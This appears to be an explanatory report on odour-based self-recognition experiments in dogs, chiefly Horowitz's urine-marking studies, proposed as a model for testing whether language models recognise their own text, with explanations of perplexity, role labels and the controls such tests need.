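# Odour-based self-recognition in dogs as a model for testing whether language models recognise their own text

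## The mirror mark test and the terms needed to compare dogs with language models

The mirror mark test is an experiment that checks whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror. The experimenter secretly puts a mark on the animal's body, in a place the animal can see only by reflection, and the animal passes if it uses the mirror to examine the mark. The psychologist Gordon Gallup published the first such test in 1970. Chimpanzees pass it and dogs do not. Young dogs often treat the reflection as another dog, and older ones come to ignore it, according to Scientific American's *Do Dogs Know Themselves?*

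Dogs rely heavily on smell, though. They leave urine for other dogs to find, and they investigate what other dogs have left. So they may fail the mirror test because it depends on sight, not because they can't recognise themselves. In *Smelling themselves* (2017), Alexandra Horowitz explored this possibility by giving dogs canisters of their own urine, with or without an added odour, and timing how long they sniffed.

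A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has no body to mark, but it does produce text. An experimenter can feed that text back to it, either unchanged or with the style altered, and measure the response. Whether this would be equivalent to the mirror test or only resemble it depends on what the mirror test measures.

### Gallup's procedure

Gallup described the experiment in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977). He kept each chimpanzee alone in a small cage, in an otherwise empty room, facing a full-length mirror for ten days. At first the animals bobbed, vocalised and threatened, as they would in front of another chimpanzee. After the second or third day this behaviour faded, and they began to use the mirror to groom parts of the body they could not otherwise see, pick food from between their teeth and make faces. The chimpanzees needed this habituation because an animal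 that still threatens its reflection as if it were another chimpanzee cannot use it to notice something odd about its own brow.

Gallup was already persuaded that the chimpanzees recognised themselves, but he expected his colleagues to want more evidence, so he added the mark. He anaesthetised each chimpanzee, removed the mirror, and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear with a bright red dye. He had checked on his own skin that the dye had no smell or feel. Once the animals had recovered, he counted how often they touched the marks without the mirror. When he brought the mirror back, touches to the marks rose more than 25-fold, and some chimpanzees inspected or sniffed the fingers they had used.

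The count without a mirror shows that the chimpanzees had not felt the dye. Gallup also marked several chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and treated the reflection as another animal, so the others must have learned to recognise themselves during the ten days.

Later researchers added a sham mark, in which the experimenter goes through the motions of marking the animal but leaves nothing visible. If the animal still reaches for the spot, it is reacting to the handling rather than the sight of a mark. (Horowitz credits sham-marked controls to Gallup's 1970 experiment, but Gallup's own account mentions none.) In *Mirror self-recognition* (2015), Anderson and Gallup cite Koko, a gorilla trained in sign language. She almost never touched the target area in sham sessions, but touched it nearly 50 times when she had a real mark and a mirror.

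The psychologist Cecilia Heyes objected in 1994 that the anaesthetic might explain the result. Chimpanzees touch themselves less while groggy, so they would touch the marks more as the drug wore off, with or without a mirror. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito seem to settle the question in *The Mirror Test*. They reply that if the drug were the cause, touching would increase gradually, whereas chimpanzees touch the marks as soon as the mirror appears and then lose interest. The animals also touched the marked brow and ear, but almost never the unmarked ones.

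### What a pass is taken to show

Gallup and his co-authors think a pass shows self-awareness, which in its most basic form is the ability to become the object of one's own attention. They argue that an animal cannot work out who is in the mirror without some prior sense of self. Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror?* reports that Gallup's former student Daniel Povinelli thinks a pass takes much less. On his view, which the 1970 results do not rule out, the chimpanzee only has to notice that the body in the mirror looks and moves like its own, and infer that a spot on that body means a spot on its own.

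Researchers have reported that great apes, bottlenose dolphins, Asian elephants, magpies, Indian house crows and the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, pass the mirror mark test. Gallup accepts only the results for chimpanzees and, with some reservations, orangutans. The dispute over species reflects a disagreement about whether self-recognition is all-or-nothing. De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, argued that it comes in degrees. His example is the brown capuchin monkey, which does not pass the test. Females made about 38 times more eye contact with their reflection than with an unfamiliar monkey, so they did not take the reflection for a stranger, though they may not have known who it was.

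### What the test demands besides self-recognition

An animal that can recognise itself may still fail the mark test if it doesn't look in the mirror or doesn't care about what it sees. Gorillas tend to avoid each other's gaze, and some researchers suspect that this is why most of them fail. The evidence for this is poor, because two zoo gorillas still failed when experimenters angled the mirrors so that the animals could not meet their own eyes. Dogs see well enough to use a mirror to find food or objects behind them, but they show little interest in their reflections.

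The animal also has to care about the mark. The clearest evidence comes from the cleaner wrasse, which eats small brown parasites off other fish. In *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) report that 37 of 38 fish with a brown mark on the throat and a large mirror passed the test by scraping their throats. None of ten passed with a blue or green mark of the same size in the same place. If the experimenters had chosen blue, they would have recorded that the species failed. Gallup's group checks for this problem by putting a second mark where the animal can see it directly, such as on the wrist. In one such study, gorillas showed avid interest in the wrist mark but ignored the one on the brow, so indifference to marks cannot explain why they failed the mirror test.

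Finally, the animal needs some way to examine the spot, as apes do with their fingers and elephants with their trunks. De Waal points out that taking the test literally would lead to the absurd conclusion that only animals with hands, trunks or flexible necks can have a self-concept. *Through the looking glass* explains that researchers studying dolphins and fish have resorted to simpler measures, such as how long an animal looks at a mark. These are easier to collect but harder to interpret. When cotton-top tamarins with brightly dyed hair tufts looked longer into a mirror, one team interpreted this as self-recognition. Gallup and his co-authors replied that any tamarin would stare at what appeared to be another tamarin with bright purple hair.

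Dogs are poorly suited to most of these demands, whether or not they can recognise themselves. Smell is their main sense, and Horowitz notes that they groom far less than apes do. Other evidence shows that they keep some track of themselves. *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle* reports that dogs passed a test of whether they know when their own body is in the way.

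This report uses "test channel" to mean the sense or signal through which a test presents the subject to itself, together with the response through which the subject can show recognition. In Gallup's test the channel is sight and touching, and in Horowitz's it is smell and sniffing. For a language model the input is always text, but the response can be the model's answer to a question, a shift in its predictions, or a pattern in the numbers inside the network. A model could well show recognition through one of these responses and not another.

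### Discrimination, familiarity and self-recognition

Much of the argument about dogs, and nearly all of the argument about language models, turns on claims of different strength that sound alike.

The weakest of these terms is discrimination, which means responding differently to two stimuli. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* reports that male garter snakes flick their tongues at a different rate over their own chemical traces than over those of a littermate on the same diet. The snakes can therefore tell the traces apart, but they could do this without knowing that either trace is their own, just as a person can prefer one wine to another without knowing who made them.

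Familiarity is a stronger claim, that the animal treats the stimulus as something it has met before. It is hard to separate from self-recognition because an animal's own smell is probably the one it has met most often. A weak response to its own odour and a strong response to a stranger's could come from self-recognition or from loss of interest in a familiar smell. Szabo and Ringler (2023), in *Geckos differentiate self from other using both skin and faecal chemicals*, added a second measure to this comparison. They offered tokay geckos swabs carrying their own scent or an unfamiliar gecko's, and counted tongue-flicks at the swab. They also counted flicks at the floor of the home enclosure, which carries the gecko's own scent, as a sign that the animal was comparing the swab's scent with its own.

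Self-recognition means that the animal takes the stimulus as coming from itself. Kohda and his co-authors describe an experiment with photographs that shows what evidence this claim needs. Cleaner wrasse that had already passed the mirror test attacked photographs of unknown fish but not photographs of themselves. Familiarity could explain that difference. But when an unmarked fish saw a photograph of itself with a brown spot painted on the throat, it scraped its own throat, and a stranger's photograph with the same spot had no such effect. The scraping is hard to explain by familiarity alone, and Povinelli's matching of movements cannot explain it because photographs do not move. Urine samples and pages of text do not move with their source either, so this experiment is a better precedent for both than the mirror test.

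The same levels apply to a language model. It may process its own text differently from other text, but perhaps only because its own text is easy to predict, as is some text it didn't write, such as the Lord's Prayer.

### Surprise, perplexity and output entropy

A text is "easy to predict" when a language model assigns high probabilities to its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats. When somebody else supplies the text, the model computes the probabilities in the same way, but the next token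 comes from the supplied text. Researchers can therefore measure how a model responds to a text without asking it anything.

The measurements are:

- **Surprise** of a token = −ln p(token | the text before it)
- **Perplexity** of a text = exp(average surprise per token)
- **Output entropy** at a position = −Σ p ln p, summed over every token that could come next

Surprise and entropy are measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. A token that the model gave a probability of 1 has a surprise of zero, and surprise grows as the token's probability falls. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across all tokens.

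Suppose a text begins "The dog" and continues "sniffed the snow". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume only three tokens are possible at each step.

| Token that came | Its probability | Probabilities of the other two | Surprise | Output entropy just before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sniffed | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| the | 0.8 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| snow | 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.64 |

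The average surprise is 1.07 nats, and the perplexity is exp(1.07), or about 2.9. The model did about as well as if it were guessing evenly among three tokens.

Entropy is the same for "the" and "snow" because the model was equally confident both times, but surprise is ten times higher for "snow" because that confidence was misplaced. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty before it sees the next token, while surprise measures how unlikely the model thought that token was. A text can therefore raise one without raising the other, so an experimenter who wants a counterpart to sniffing time has to choose between them. Low perplexity indicates something like familiarity, but it is not by itself evidence that the model treats a text as its own.

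### Post-training and role labels

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, nearly all of it by other writers. The result is called a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows. The developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and then usually on ratings of its answers or on tasks with checkable results, until it behaves as an assistant.

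Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) argue in *From Simulation to Enaction* that post-training changes what a model gains from recognising its own text. During pretraining, a model never receives its own output as input, so it gains nothing from learning what that output looks like. An assistant's earlier words, however, become context for its later ones. Researchers call text on-policy when the model generated it in the context at hand, and off-policy when it came from anywhere else. If Asvin G. and Lindsey are right, a post-trained model should treat on-policy and off-policy text differently and a base model should not, so the base model is a useful control.

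Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that a post-trained model receives a conversation as one continuous sequence of tokens rather than as separate messages. Special tokens, called role labels, show where each message begins and whether it belongs to the user, the assistant (the model) or the system (the developer's standing instructions). The format of these labels differs between models, even those built on the same base model, and a model given the wrong format performs much worse.

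The role label on a message may not match who wrote it. Programmers routinely write the start of the assistant's reply and let the model continue it, which is called prefilling. They can also paste the model's own words into a user message. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message, so that only the label differed. They state that the model need not have generated the text under the assistant label.

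A dog sniffing a canister can use only the odour, whereas a model in a conversation can use both the wording of a text and the label that marks its author. In ordinary use the wording and the label nearly always agree, and an experiment that keeps them in agreement cannot show which one the model responded to.

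## The dog odour experiments: design and results

Before Horowitz published her study, two researchers had used urine to test whether dogs recognise themselves. Both compared dogs' responses to their own urine and to other dogs' urine, without altering the odour. These experiments could show whether a dog distinguishes its own urine from that of other dogs, but they had no counterpart to Gallup's red dye. Horowitz added one, and that addition causes most of the difficulty in interpreting her results.

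### Yellow snow and the sniff test

*Observations of Scent-Marking and Discriminating Self from Others by a Domestic Dog* (Bekoff, 2001) reports an experiment that the ethologist Marc Bekoff ran over five winters while walking his dog Jethro along a bicycle path near Boulder, Colorado. After Jethro or another dog urinated on the snow, Bekoff waited until Jethro was elsewhere, scooped up the yellow clump in a gloved hand, and pressed it into the snow farther down the trail. When Jethro reached it, Bekoff noted whether the dog sniffed it for more or less than three seconds, and whether he urinated on it.

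When Jethro arrived within about ten seconds, 89.5% of his sniffs at his own urine lasted less than three seconds, compared with 18.8% for other males' urine and 16.3% for females'. He urinated over his own sample 21.1% of the time, compared with 86.8% for other males' samples and 77.6% for females'.

The difference in sniffing shrank when Jethro took longer to arrive. Short sniffs at his own urine fell to 54.3% when he arrived between ten seconds and two minutes later, and to 44.3% between two and five minutes, while his response to other dogs' urine hardly changed. Bekoff writes in his abstract that Jethro's interest in his own urine waned with time, but these figures show it growing. A dog that has just urinated may be temporarily tired of the smell, or Jethro may have been more puzzled to find his own urine 50 metres down the trail than five. Delay and distance increased together, so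 the study cannot separate these explanations.

Bekoff's study also used only one dog, Jethro, and Bekoff knew whose urine Jethro was sniffing when he judged each sniff. He recommended that later studies use observers who did not know. The direction of the result is still believable, because Bekoff cites a 1981 laboratory study by Dunbar and Carmichael in which male beagles sniffed other males' urine for an average of 6.2 seconds and their own for 3.5. Scientific American quotes Bekoff as crediting Jethro with a sense of "mine-ness" but not necessarily of "I-ness".

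Cazzolla Gatti (2016), in *Self-consciousness*, reported a similar test under more controlled conditions. Science News Explores' *Do dogs have a sense of self?* describes the procedure. Roberto Cazzolla Gatti, an ethologist then at Tomsk State University, used four dogs that had lived together outdoors for most of their lives. He soaked cotton in each dog's urine and set out five containers, one for each dog and one with clean cotton. He released the dogs one at a time and timed how long each sniffed at each container, then repeated the test with all four together. Every dog spent much less time sniffing its own urine than the others', and often ignored its own. Cazzolla Gatti argued that a dog that recognises a smell as "mine" must be self-aware.

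Cazzolla Gatti's dogs all knew one another, so they were not simply preferring the scent of strangers. *How neglecting original scientific research and claiming for (re)discovering brings us back*, his later commentary, quotes his finding that three of the four dogs sniffed clean cotton for longer than their own urine. He suggests that the dogs had no interest in their own scent but checked the cotton more carefully because they expected it to smell of something. He also found that sniffing time varied with age, and took this as strong support for the idea that self-recognition develops as dogs get older, but four dogs are too few to support it strongly.

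### Translating the mark test into smell

Horowitz divided the mark test into a stimulus, a medium in which the animal investigates it, and a means of investigating it. She then looked for an equivalent of each for dogs, as other researchers had done for dolphins.

| Element | Chimpanzee | Dolphin | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Its reflection, with dye on the face | Its reflection, with a mark on the body | Its own urine, with an added odour |
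| Medium | Mirror | Reflective wall of the tank | Canister |
| Means of investigation | Exploring the mark by hand | Body movements directed at the mark | Longer sniffing |

Plain urine takes the place of the sham mark, because it gives the dog the same experience with nothing new to find. Horowitz also presented the added odour by itself, since a dog might sniff marked urine only because it liked the added odour. Mirror studies had not included an equivalent control.

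As in the mirror test, exploring the mark was enough, and the dog did not have to do anything about the odour.

However, the translation changes the test. Gallup's dye was on the chimpanzee's brow, and the mirror showed the animal its body as it was at that moment. In Horowitz's test, the odour was in a tin, along with urine the dog had left behind hours before. The dog had nothing new on its body to discover, but Gallup and Anderson later objected that a dog that recognised the odour should have gone on to sniff itself. Horowitz accepts part of this difficulty, noting that a person may acknowledge an odour as coming from them without considering it identical with their "self".

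She also points out that her dogs had only seconds with each sample, while animals in mirror studies had many minutes or hours with the mirror. This difference is less impressive than it sounds, because Gallup's chimpanzees had to learn what a mirror was, and dogs have smelled their own urine all their lives.

Cazzolla Gatti dismisses the added odour as misleading and denies that it extends the mirror test. That is a strange objection from him, because the passage he quotes from his own 2016 paper suggests chemically modifying dogs' urine in future tests. (He also complains that Horowitz failed to cite that paper. She did cite it.)

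### Experiment 1: diseased tissue as the mark

Horowitz ran the first experiment at a dog training club in White Plains, New York, in the winter of 2014–15. All 36 dogs had taken at least one class in nosework, a sport in which dogs search for odours. In preliminary observations, dogs without such experience had not reliably approached the canisters, and some would not leave their owners.

The owners collected urine from their dogs that day or the day before. An assistant then put 1.5 millilitres into small round tins with three air holes in the lid. Horowitz used five kinds of sample:

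- Self: the dog's own urine
- Self-Modified: the dog's own urine with the mark odour added
- Modified: the mark odour without the urine
- Other: the urine of a dog the subject did not know
- Family: the urine of a second dog from the same household

Horowitz used spleen tissue from a dog with lymphosarcoma, a cancer, as the mark. She wanted an odour that her dogs would certainly notice, and untrained dogs have reportedly taken an interest in cancerous areas on their owners' bodies. She cut a sample of about two grams into eighty pieces, so each tin received roughly 25 milligrams.

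Every dog faced three pairings in random order: Self with Self-Modified, Self with Other, and Self-Modified with Modified. Seventeen dogs that lived with another dog also had a trial of Self with Family.

In each trial the experimenter knelt 2.5 metres from the dog and put down a tin of water, with a sample tin about 75 centimetres away on each side. The water was a decoy to draw the dog towards the row of tins and away from the experimenter, and visits to it did not count. The experimenter tapped the two sample tins, asked "What's this?" in a high-pitched voice, and then went to the wall and stood with her back turned. The owner then let go of the dog. Horowitz asked owners to count how often the dog looked back at them, so that they would not look at the tins. The dog had 30 seconds from when it first paid attention to a sample, and could finish its sniff if it was still at a tin when the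 time ran out.

Neither the experimenter nor the owner knew what was in the tins, and neither did Horowitz when she scored the videos frame by frame. She counted a dog as sniffing from the moment its nose came within ten centimetres of a tin until it moved its head away. A second person scored a third of the trials, and their timings correlated at 0.99 with hers. This method is a large improvement on Bekoff's, although it measures only how long the nose stayed near the tin.

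If a dog did not approach both samples, Horowitz ran the trial again with the owner kneeling behind each tin in turn, holding it at the height of the dog's nose and asking "What's this?" for ten seconds. Twenty-nine of the 36 dogs had at least one trial of this kind. Owners followed the same script for both tins, so they had no obvious way to favour one, but a dog investigates less freely with a tin held up to its nose than it does on a walk. Horowitz compared these trials with the standard ones, found the same trend in all but one comparison, and pooled them. She analysed only trials in which the dog had investigated both samples, which left 109 trials from 35 dogs because one dog never investigated both.

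### How long the dogs sniffed

Horowitz compared sniffing times with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each dog, the test subtracts the time at one tin from the time at the other. It ranks these differences by size, ignoring their sign, and adds up the ranks separately for the dogs that favoured each tin. If dogs have no preference, the two totals should be about equal. Z is the number of standard deviations between a total and the value expected with no preference, and its sign depends only on which total the researcher uses.

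The expected rank total for n dogs is n(n + 1)/4, and its standard deviation is √[n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24]. For the 32 dogs that compared Self with Self-Modified, these are 264 and about 53.5. A Z of 3.85 therefore means that the dogs that sniffed longer at Self-Modified accounted for roughly 470 of the 528 rank points.

Ranking suits these data because a few dogs sniffed for far longer than the rest. One sniffed the unknown dog's urine for 43.3 seconds and its own for 3.7. That difference would strongly affect an average, but in a ranking it counts only as one of the largest.

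The table gives the results. P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the dogs had no preference. Cohen's d, which Horowitz gives for two of the comparisons, is the size of the difference relative to the spread of the times.

| Comparison in Experiment 1 | Dogs | Longer sniffing at | Z | P | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Modified and Self | 32 | Self-Modified | −3.85 | 0.0001 | 0.90 |
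| Other and Self | 33 | Other | −3.12 | 0.002 | |
| Self-Modified and Modified | 31 | No significant difference | 1.76 | 0.078 | 0.32 |
| Self and Family | 13 | No significant difference | −0.53 | 0.60 | |

Consistent with the main prediction, dogs spent longer investigating their own urine when something had been added to it, and the effect was large.

Horowitz compared Other with Self to check that dogs behave with canisters as they do outdoors, and they did. But the "Other" urine always came from the same dog, Horowitz's own seven-year-old neutered male. She had frozen it for up to 14 days, while the subjects' own samples were at most a day old. She cites earlier work in which freezing made no difference to how long dogs investigated. Even so, 33 dogs preferring one dog's urine to their own is weaker evidence about unknown dogs in general than one would infer from the P value.

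The Family result differs from Cazzolla Gatti's, whose dogs sniffed their companions' urine for much longer than their own. Horowitz's dogs sniffed the two for about the same time. She suggests that a housemate's odour is as familiar to a dog as its own. If so, sniffing time in her study could not show whether dogs distinguished their own odour from a housemate's, at least when the urine was unaltered. Both studies were small, with 13 dogs in one and four in the other, so it is hard to say which result to believe.

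The comparison of Self-Modified with Modified was the most problematic. Both tins contained diseased spleen tissue, but only Self-Modified also contained the dog's urine. If the dogs cared about a change to their own odour, they should have preferred Self-Modified, but the preference was too weak to be significant. They might have sniffed their modified urine only because the spleen tissue interested them. Horowitz acknowledged that this made any definitive interpretation of her main result premature.

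Horowitz also counted how often a dog returned to a tin it had already smelled. Dogs made more return visits when the tins held Self and Self-Modified than when they held Self-Modified and Modified (Z = −1.73, 22 dogs). She took this as a sign that the marked urine interested the dogs in relation to their own odour, not merely in itself.

The evidence for that is weak. She reports P = 0.042, which is the one-tailed value for this Z, the probability of a difference that large in the predicted direction only. The two-tailed value, which she used for sniffing times, is about 0.084, which is not significant. A one-tailed test is defensible here because she had predicted the direction, but she does not label it as one. Dogs also did not return significantly more often in this pairing than when the tins held Self and Other (P = 0.166), so her later statement that they returned more often than "in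 other trials" is too broad.

### Experiment 2: changing the mark to anise

Diseased tissue is a poor equivalent of Gallup's odourless dye, which mattered to the chimpanzees only as a change in their appearance. Horowitz suspected that the tissue was too salient, and that dogs' general liking for new things might also have affected the results.

The dogs' reactions support her suspicion. In eleven cases she saw what she called "disgust": the dog began to sniff, then jerked its head away, often while pulling back its lips, licking the air, raising a paw or retreating. Nine of the eleven involved a tin containing the mark. These reactions also make sniffing time harder to interpret. Longer sniffing can show that a dog noticed a difference, but a dog that recoils has also noticed something and is recorded as sniffing for less time, so a shorter time may mean boredom or revulsion.

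For the second experiment, in early 2016, Horowitz replaced the tissue with anise oil on a small piece of cotton. The Modified tin held this cotton in 1.5 millilitres of water, so the two marked tins held the same amount of liquid. She tested 12 dogs at a day-care centre in New York City, and again one dog failed to approach both tins in any trial. Nosework uses anise as a target odour at the intermediate and advanced levels. Horowitz admitted only dogs that had taken no more than a beginners' class or whose owners described them as "sniffy". This excluded dogs that might have learned to search for anise.

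She dropped the Other and Family samples and added a direct comparison of Self with Modified. Otherwise the procedure was the same.

| Comparison in Experiment 2 | Dogs | Longer sniffing at | P | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Modified and Self | 11 | Self-Modified | 0.043 | 0.58 |
| Self-Modified and Modified | 10 | Self-Modified | 0.018 | 1.15 |
| Self and Modified | 8 | No significant difference | above 0.5 | |

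This time the dogs preferred their marked urine both to their plain urine and to the mark alone. Horowitz concluded that they were interested in the mark when it appeared "in combination with or on the dog's own odour", not in the mark itself. Self and Modified did not differ, which agrees with this, since neither ingredient seemed much more attractive than the other. Eight dogs are too few to establish that the two were equally attractive, and Horowitz notes that the sample is small.

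The other two results are not very secure either. Horowitz made three comparisons and did not adjust for the greater chance of a false positive this creates. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0167. The two p-values, 0.043 and 0.018, are both above that. The main result of Experiment 1, at 0.0001, would still be significant.

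The best-supported finding, that dogs sniff their marked urine for longer than their plain urine, is also the least informative, because the appeal of the mark could explain it. The evidence against that explanation comes from ten dogs in a later experiment, after the 31 dogs in the first experiment had failed to show the same effect. Horowitz's explanation for the difference, that spleen was too interesting and anise was not, is plausible, but it would be more convincing if anise had been tested on another thirty dogs.

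### Which dogs took part, and Horowitz's reservations

The dogs in Experiment 1 had nosework training and owners who encouraged them to sniff, and those in Experiment 2 were nosework beginners or known for sniffing a lot. Choosing these dogs over typical pets was a reasonable way to get dogs to approach the tins, but the results may not hold for dogs whose owners discourage sniffing.

Only five dogs in the first experiment and one in the second were intact. Other studies have found that neutered and intact dogs investigate odours differently, but Horowitz had too few intact dogs to compare the groups. She advises researchers studying responses to other dogs' odours to take neutering into account.

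Horowitz's most important reservation is that the dogs may simply have preferred unfamiliar smells, which would explain why they sniffed Other and Self-Modified for longer than Self. She replies that calling a dog's own odour "familiar" may already concede some recognition of it. This is unpersuasive because a dog can find an odour familiar without recognising it as its own. Her better reply is that anise by itself should also have been unfamiliar, yet the dogs in Experiment 2 spent less time on it than on their marked urine. She proposed, but did not run, a comparison between Self-Modified and the marked urine of a family dog, which dogs should treat alike if they respond to any change in a familiar odour.

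She also warns that odours are difficult to control because they drift unpredictably and their concentration varies with the surroundings. She calls her test and the earlier mirror studies "partial" tests of self-recognition, arguing that even in humans an understanding of self almost certainly develops gradually.

Horowitz has described the result more cautiously over time. In the 2017 abstract, she writes that the dogs' behaviour "implies a recognition" of the odour as their own, while in the paper's general discussion she uses the word "suggestive". In *Discrimination of Person Odor by Owned Domestic Dogs* (2020), a later study of how dogs respond to people's odours, she summarises the earlier finding as showing that dogs can distinguish their normal odour from a modified version of it. The data support this claim, which is only about discrimination.

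In the 2020 experiment, Horowitz repeatedly presented dogs with a T-shirt their owner had slept in, until their sniffing time had fallen by at least half, and then gave them a stranger's. Of the 27 dogs that lost interest in the owner's shirt, 26 sniffed the stranger's for longer. She notes that this does not show that the dogs connected the familiar scent with their owner. Similarly, if a dog distinguishes its own urine from another dog's, that does not show that it connects the scent with itself.

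### Replications and related experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated Horowitz's experiment on dogs. *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation* (Khvatov, June 2026), a review, still relies on her 2017 paper for how dogs respond to their own altered odour. Khvatov says strong evidence would require the animal to discriminate among its own signal, a familiar animal's, an unfamiliar animal's, a modified version of its own, and a modified version of another animal's, with controls for novelty and intensity. Horowitz's Experiment 1 included the first four but no modified sample from another dog.

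In the nearest follow-up in a related species, *Grey wolf may show signs of self-awareness with the sniff test* (2021), Cazzolla Gatti, Velichevskaya and colleagues tested four captive wolves in Indiana and reported "some signs" of self-recognition. The wolves also rolled in scents, which the researchers suggest might be an olfactory equivalent of touching the mark in the mirror test. They call the study preliminary.

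Freiburger, Miller and Skinner (2024) made the comparison that Horowitz proposed, but in snakes, in *Olfactory self recognition in two species of snake*. They swabbed the bellies of garter snakes and ball pythons with cotton pads, used olive oil as the mark, and counted long and short tongue-flicks separately. Garter snakes made more long flicks towards their own marked scent than towards their own plain scent, the oil alone, or the marked scent of a familiar snake. In the last comparison, the data favoured a difference over no difference by a factor of 156. Adding oil to the familiar snake's scent had no detectable effect, so the garter snakes were not reacting to just any change in a scent they knew.

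Ball pythons showed no preference. Garter snakes showed the effect only in long tongue-flicks, not in the time they spent near each scent, which is the measure closest to Horowitz's sniffing time.

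## Whether longer sniffing shows self-recognition

Horowitz's dogs sniffed the Self-Modified sample for longer than the Self sample in both experiments. This result has at least five possible explanations, and only one requires the dog to recognise the urine as its own. A dog that recognised its own urine and noticed something odd about it would probably sniff it for longer, but so would a dog that liked the smell of anise.

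### Five explanations of the same result

The simplest explanation is that dogs are interested in the mark, whatever it is mixed with. Horowitz included the Modified sample to rule this out, and in Experiment 2, which used anise, the dogs did sniff Self-Modified for longer than Modified. However, this shows only that the mark does not account for all of the sniffing. Suppose a dog sniffs its own urine for two seconds and anise for two seconds, and that these times add up when the smells are mixed. It will then sniff the mixture for four seconds. The results fit this pattern, since the dogs sniffed the mixture for longer than either ingredient, and sniffing times for the two ingredients did not differ. Horowitz took the lack of difference between Self and Modified as a sign that neither interested the dogs much by itself, but two equally interesting smells would give the same result. To tell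 these possibilities apart, she would have had to compare each sample with something odourless. Every trial included a tin of water, but she did not score visits to it.

Another possibility, which Horowitz raised, is that dogs like anything new. The science journalist Ed Yong favoured this explanation for the first experiment, but it fits the anise results less well. A dog that cares only about novelty should sniff anise in water for longer than its own urine, and for about as long as anise in urine. The dogs did neither, although only eight dogs made the first comparison and ten the second.

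A more specific explanation is that dogs respond to a change in any smell they know well. Animals gradually stop responding to a constant stimulus, which psychologists call habituation, and start again when it changes, which researchers in this debate call dishabituation. For example, people stop hearing their refrigerator's hum but notice when its pitch changes, and this doesn't require self-recognition. A dog lives with its own smell, so a changed version of that smell might regain its attention. Unlike simple novelty, this explains why anise in the dog's urine might be more interesting than anise in water, since only the urine mixture alters a smell the dog knows.

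The dog may also mistake the marked urine for a stranger's. If the added odour changes the urine enough, the dog may no longer find it familiar, and will investigate it as it would any unknown dog's. This possibility is a problem for Experiment 1, because the Self-Modified tin contained another dog's spleen tissue, and so a stranger's smell. Anise avoids that problem but could still disguise the urine. In Gallup's test, the chimpanzees touched their own marked eyebrows, which they would have had no reason to do if they took the reflection for a stranger. Sniffing doesn't exclude the mistake in the same way, because a dog would sniff the tin whether it recognised the urine as its own or took it for a stranger's.

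Finally, the dog may recognise the urine as its own and sniff it for longer because it has changed. This explanation alone does not predict whether the dog will sniff a stranger's unmarked urine for longer than its own, because that depends on how much the dog wants to find out about strangers.

The table shows which sample dogs should sniff for longer under each explanation. "Neither" means the times should be about equal, and a dash means the explanation makes no clear prediction.

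| Explanation | Self-Modified or Self | Other or Self | Self-Modified or Modified | Self or Family | Self or Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in the mark | Self-Modified | – | Self-Modified or neither | – | – |
| Novelty | Self-Modified | Other | Neither | Neither | Modified |
| Change in a familiar smell | Self-Modified | Other | Self-Modified | Neither | – |
| Mistaken for a stranger's | Self-Modified | Other | Self-Modified | Neither | – |
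| Self-recognition | Self-Modified | – | Self-Modified | – | – |
| **What the dogs did** | Self-Modified | Other | Neither with tissue, Self-Modified with anise | Neither | Neither |

Every explanation predicts the main result. The anise experiment counts against only the novelty explanation. The familiar-smell and mistaken-stranger explanations arguably do better than self-recognition, because they also predict the results for Other and Family.

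### The missing samples and the contrast they allow

Horowitz marked only the subject's own urine. To distinguish self-recognition from other explanations, an experimenter also needs marked urine from a dog the subject lives with (Family-Modified) and from a dog it has never met (Other-Modified). The explanations then lead to different predictions, assuming the subject finds its own and its housemate's plain urine about equally interesting.

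| Explanation | Family-Modified or Family | Other-Modified or Other | Self-Modified or Family-Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in the mark | Family-Modified | Other-Modified | Neither |
| Novelty | Family-Modified | Neither, or Other-Modified by a little | Neither |
| Change in a familiar smell | Family-Modified | Neither | Neither |
| Mistaken for a stranger's | Family-Modified | Neither | Neither |
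| Self-recognition | Neither, or Family-Modified by a little | Neither, or Other-Modified by a little | Self-Modified |

The most useful quantity combines four sniffing times:

(Self-Modified − Self) − (Family-Modified − Family)

The first bracket is the extra time a dog spends sniffing its own urine because of the mark, and the second is the same measure for its housemate's urine. Subtracting one from the other removes whatever the mark adds to both.

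A dog might sniff its own urine for 3 seconds when it is plain and 6 seconds when it is marked with anise. If it also sniffs its housemate's urine for 3 and 6 seconds, the contrast is zero, and the dog has shown only that it notices anise or a change in a familiar smell. If it sniffs the housemate's urine for 3 and 4 seconds, the contrast is 3 − 1, or 2 seconds, and the mark increases sniffing time more on the dog's own urine.

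Horowitz's proposed direct comparison of Self-Modified with Family-Modified is simpler, but it can mislead if one plain sample interests the dog more than the other. Suppose the dog sniffs its housemate's plain urine for 5 seconds and the marked version for 6. The two marked samples tie at 6 seconds, so the direct comparison shows no difference, but the contrast is still 2 seconds. This could easily happen, because Cazzolla Gatti's dogs spent much longer on their companions' urine than on their own.

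A zero would mean that longer sniffing at Self-Modified is no evidence of self-recognition. It would not prove that dogs cannot recognise themselves, because a dog might know which urine is its own and be just as concerned when its housemate smells strange.

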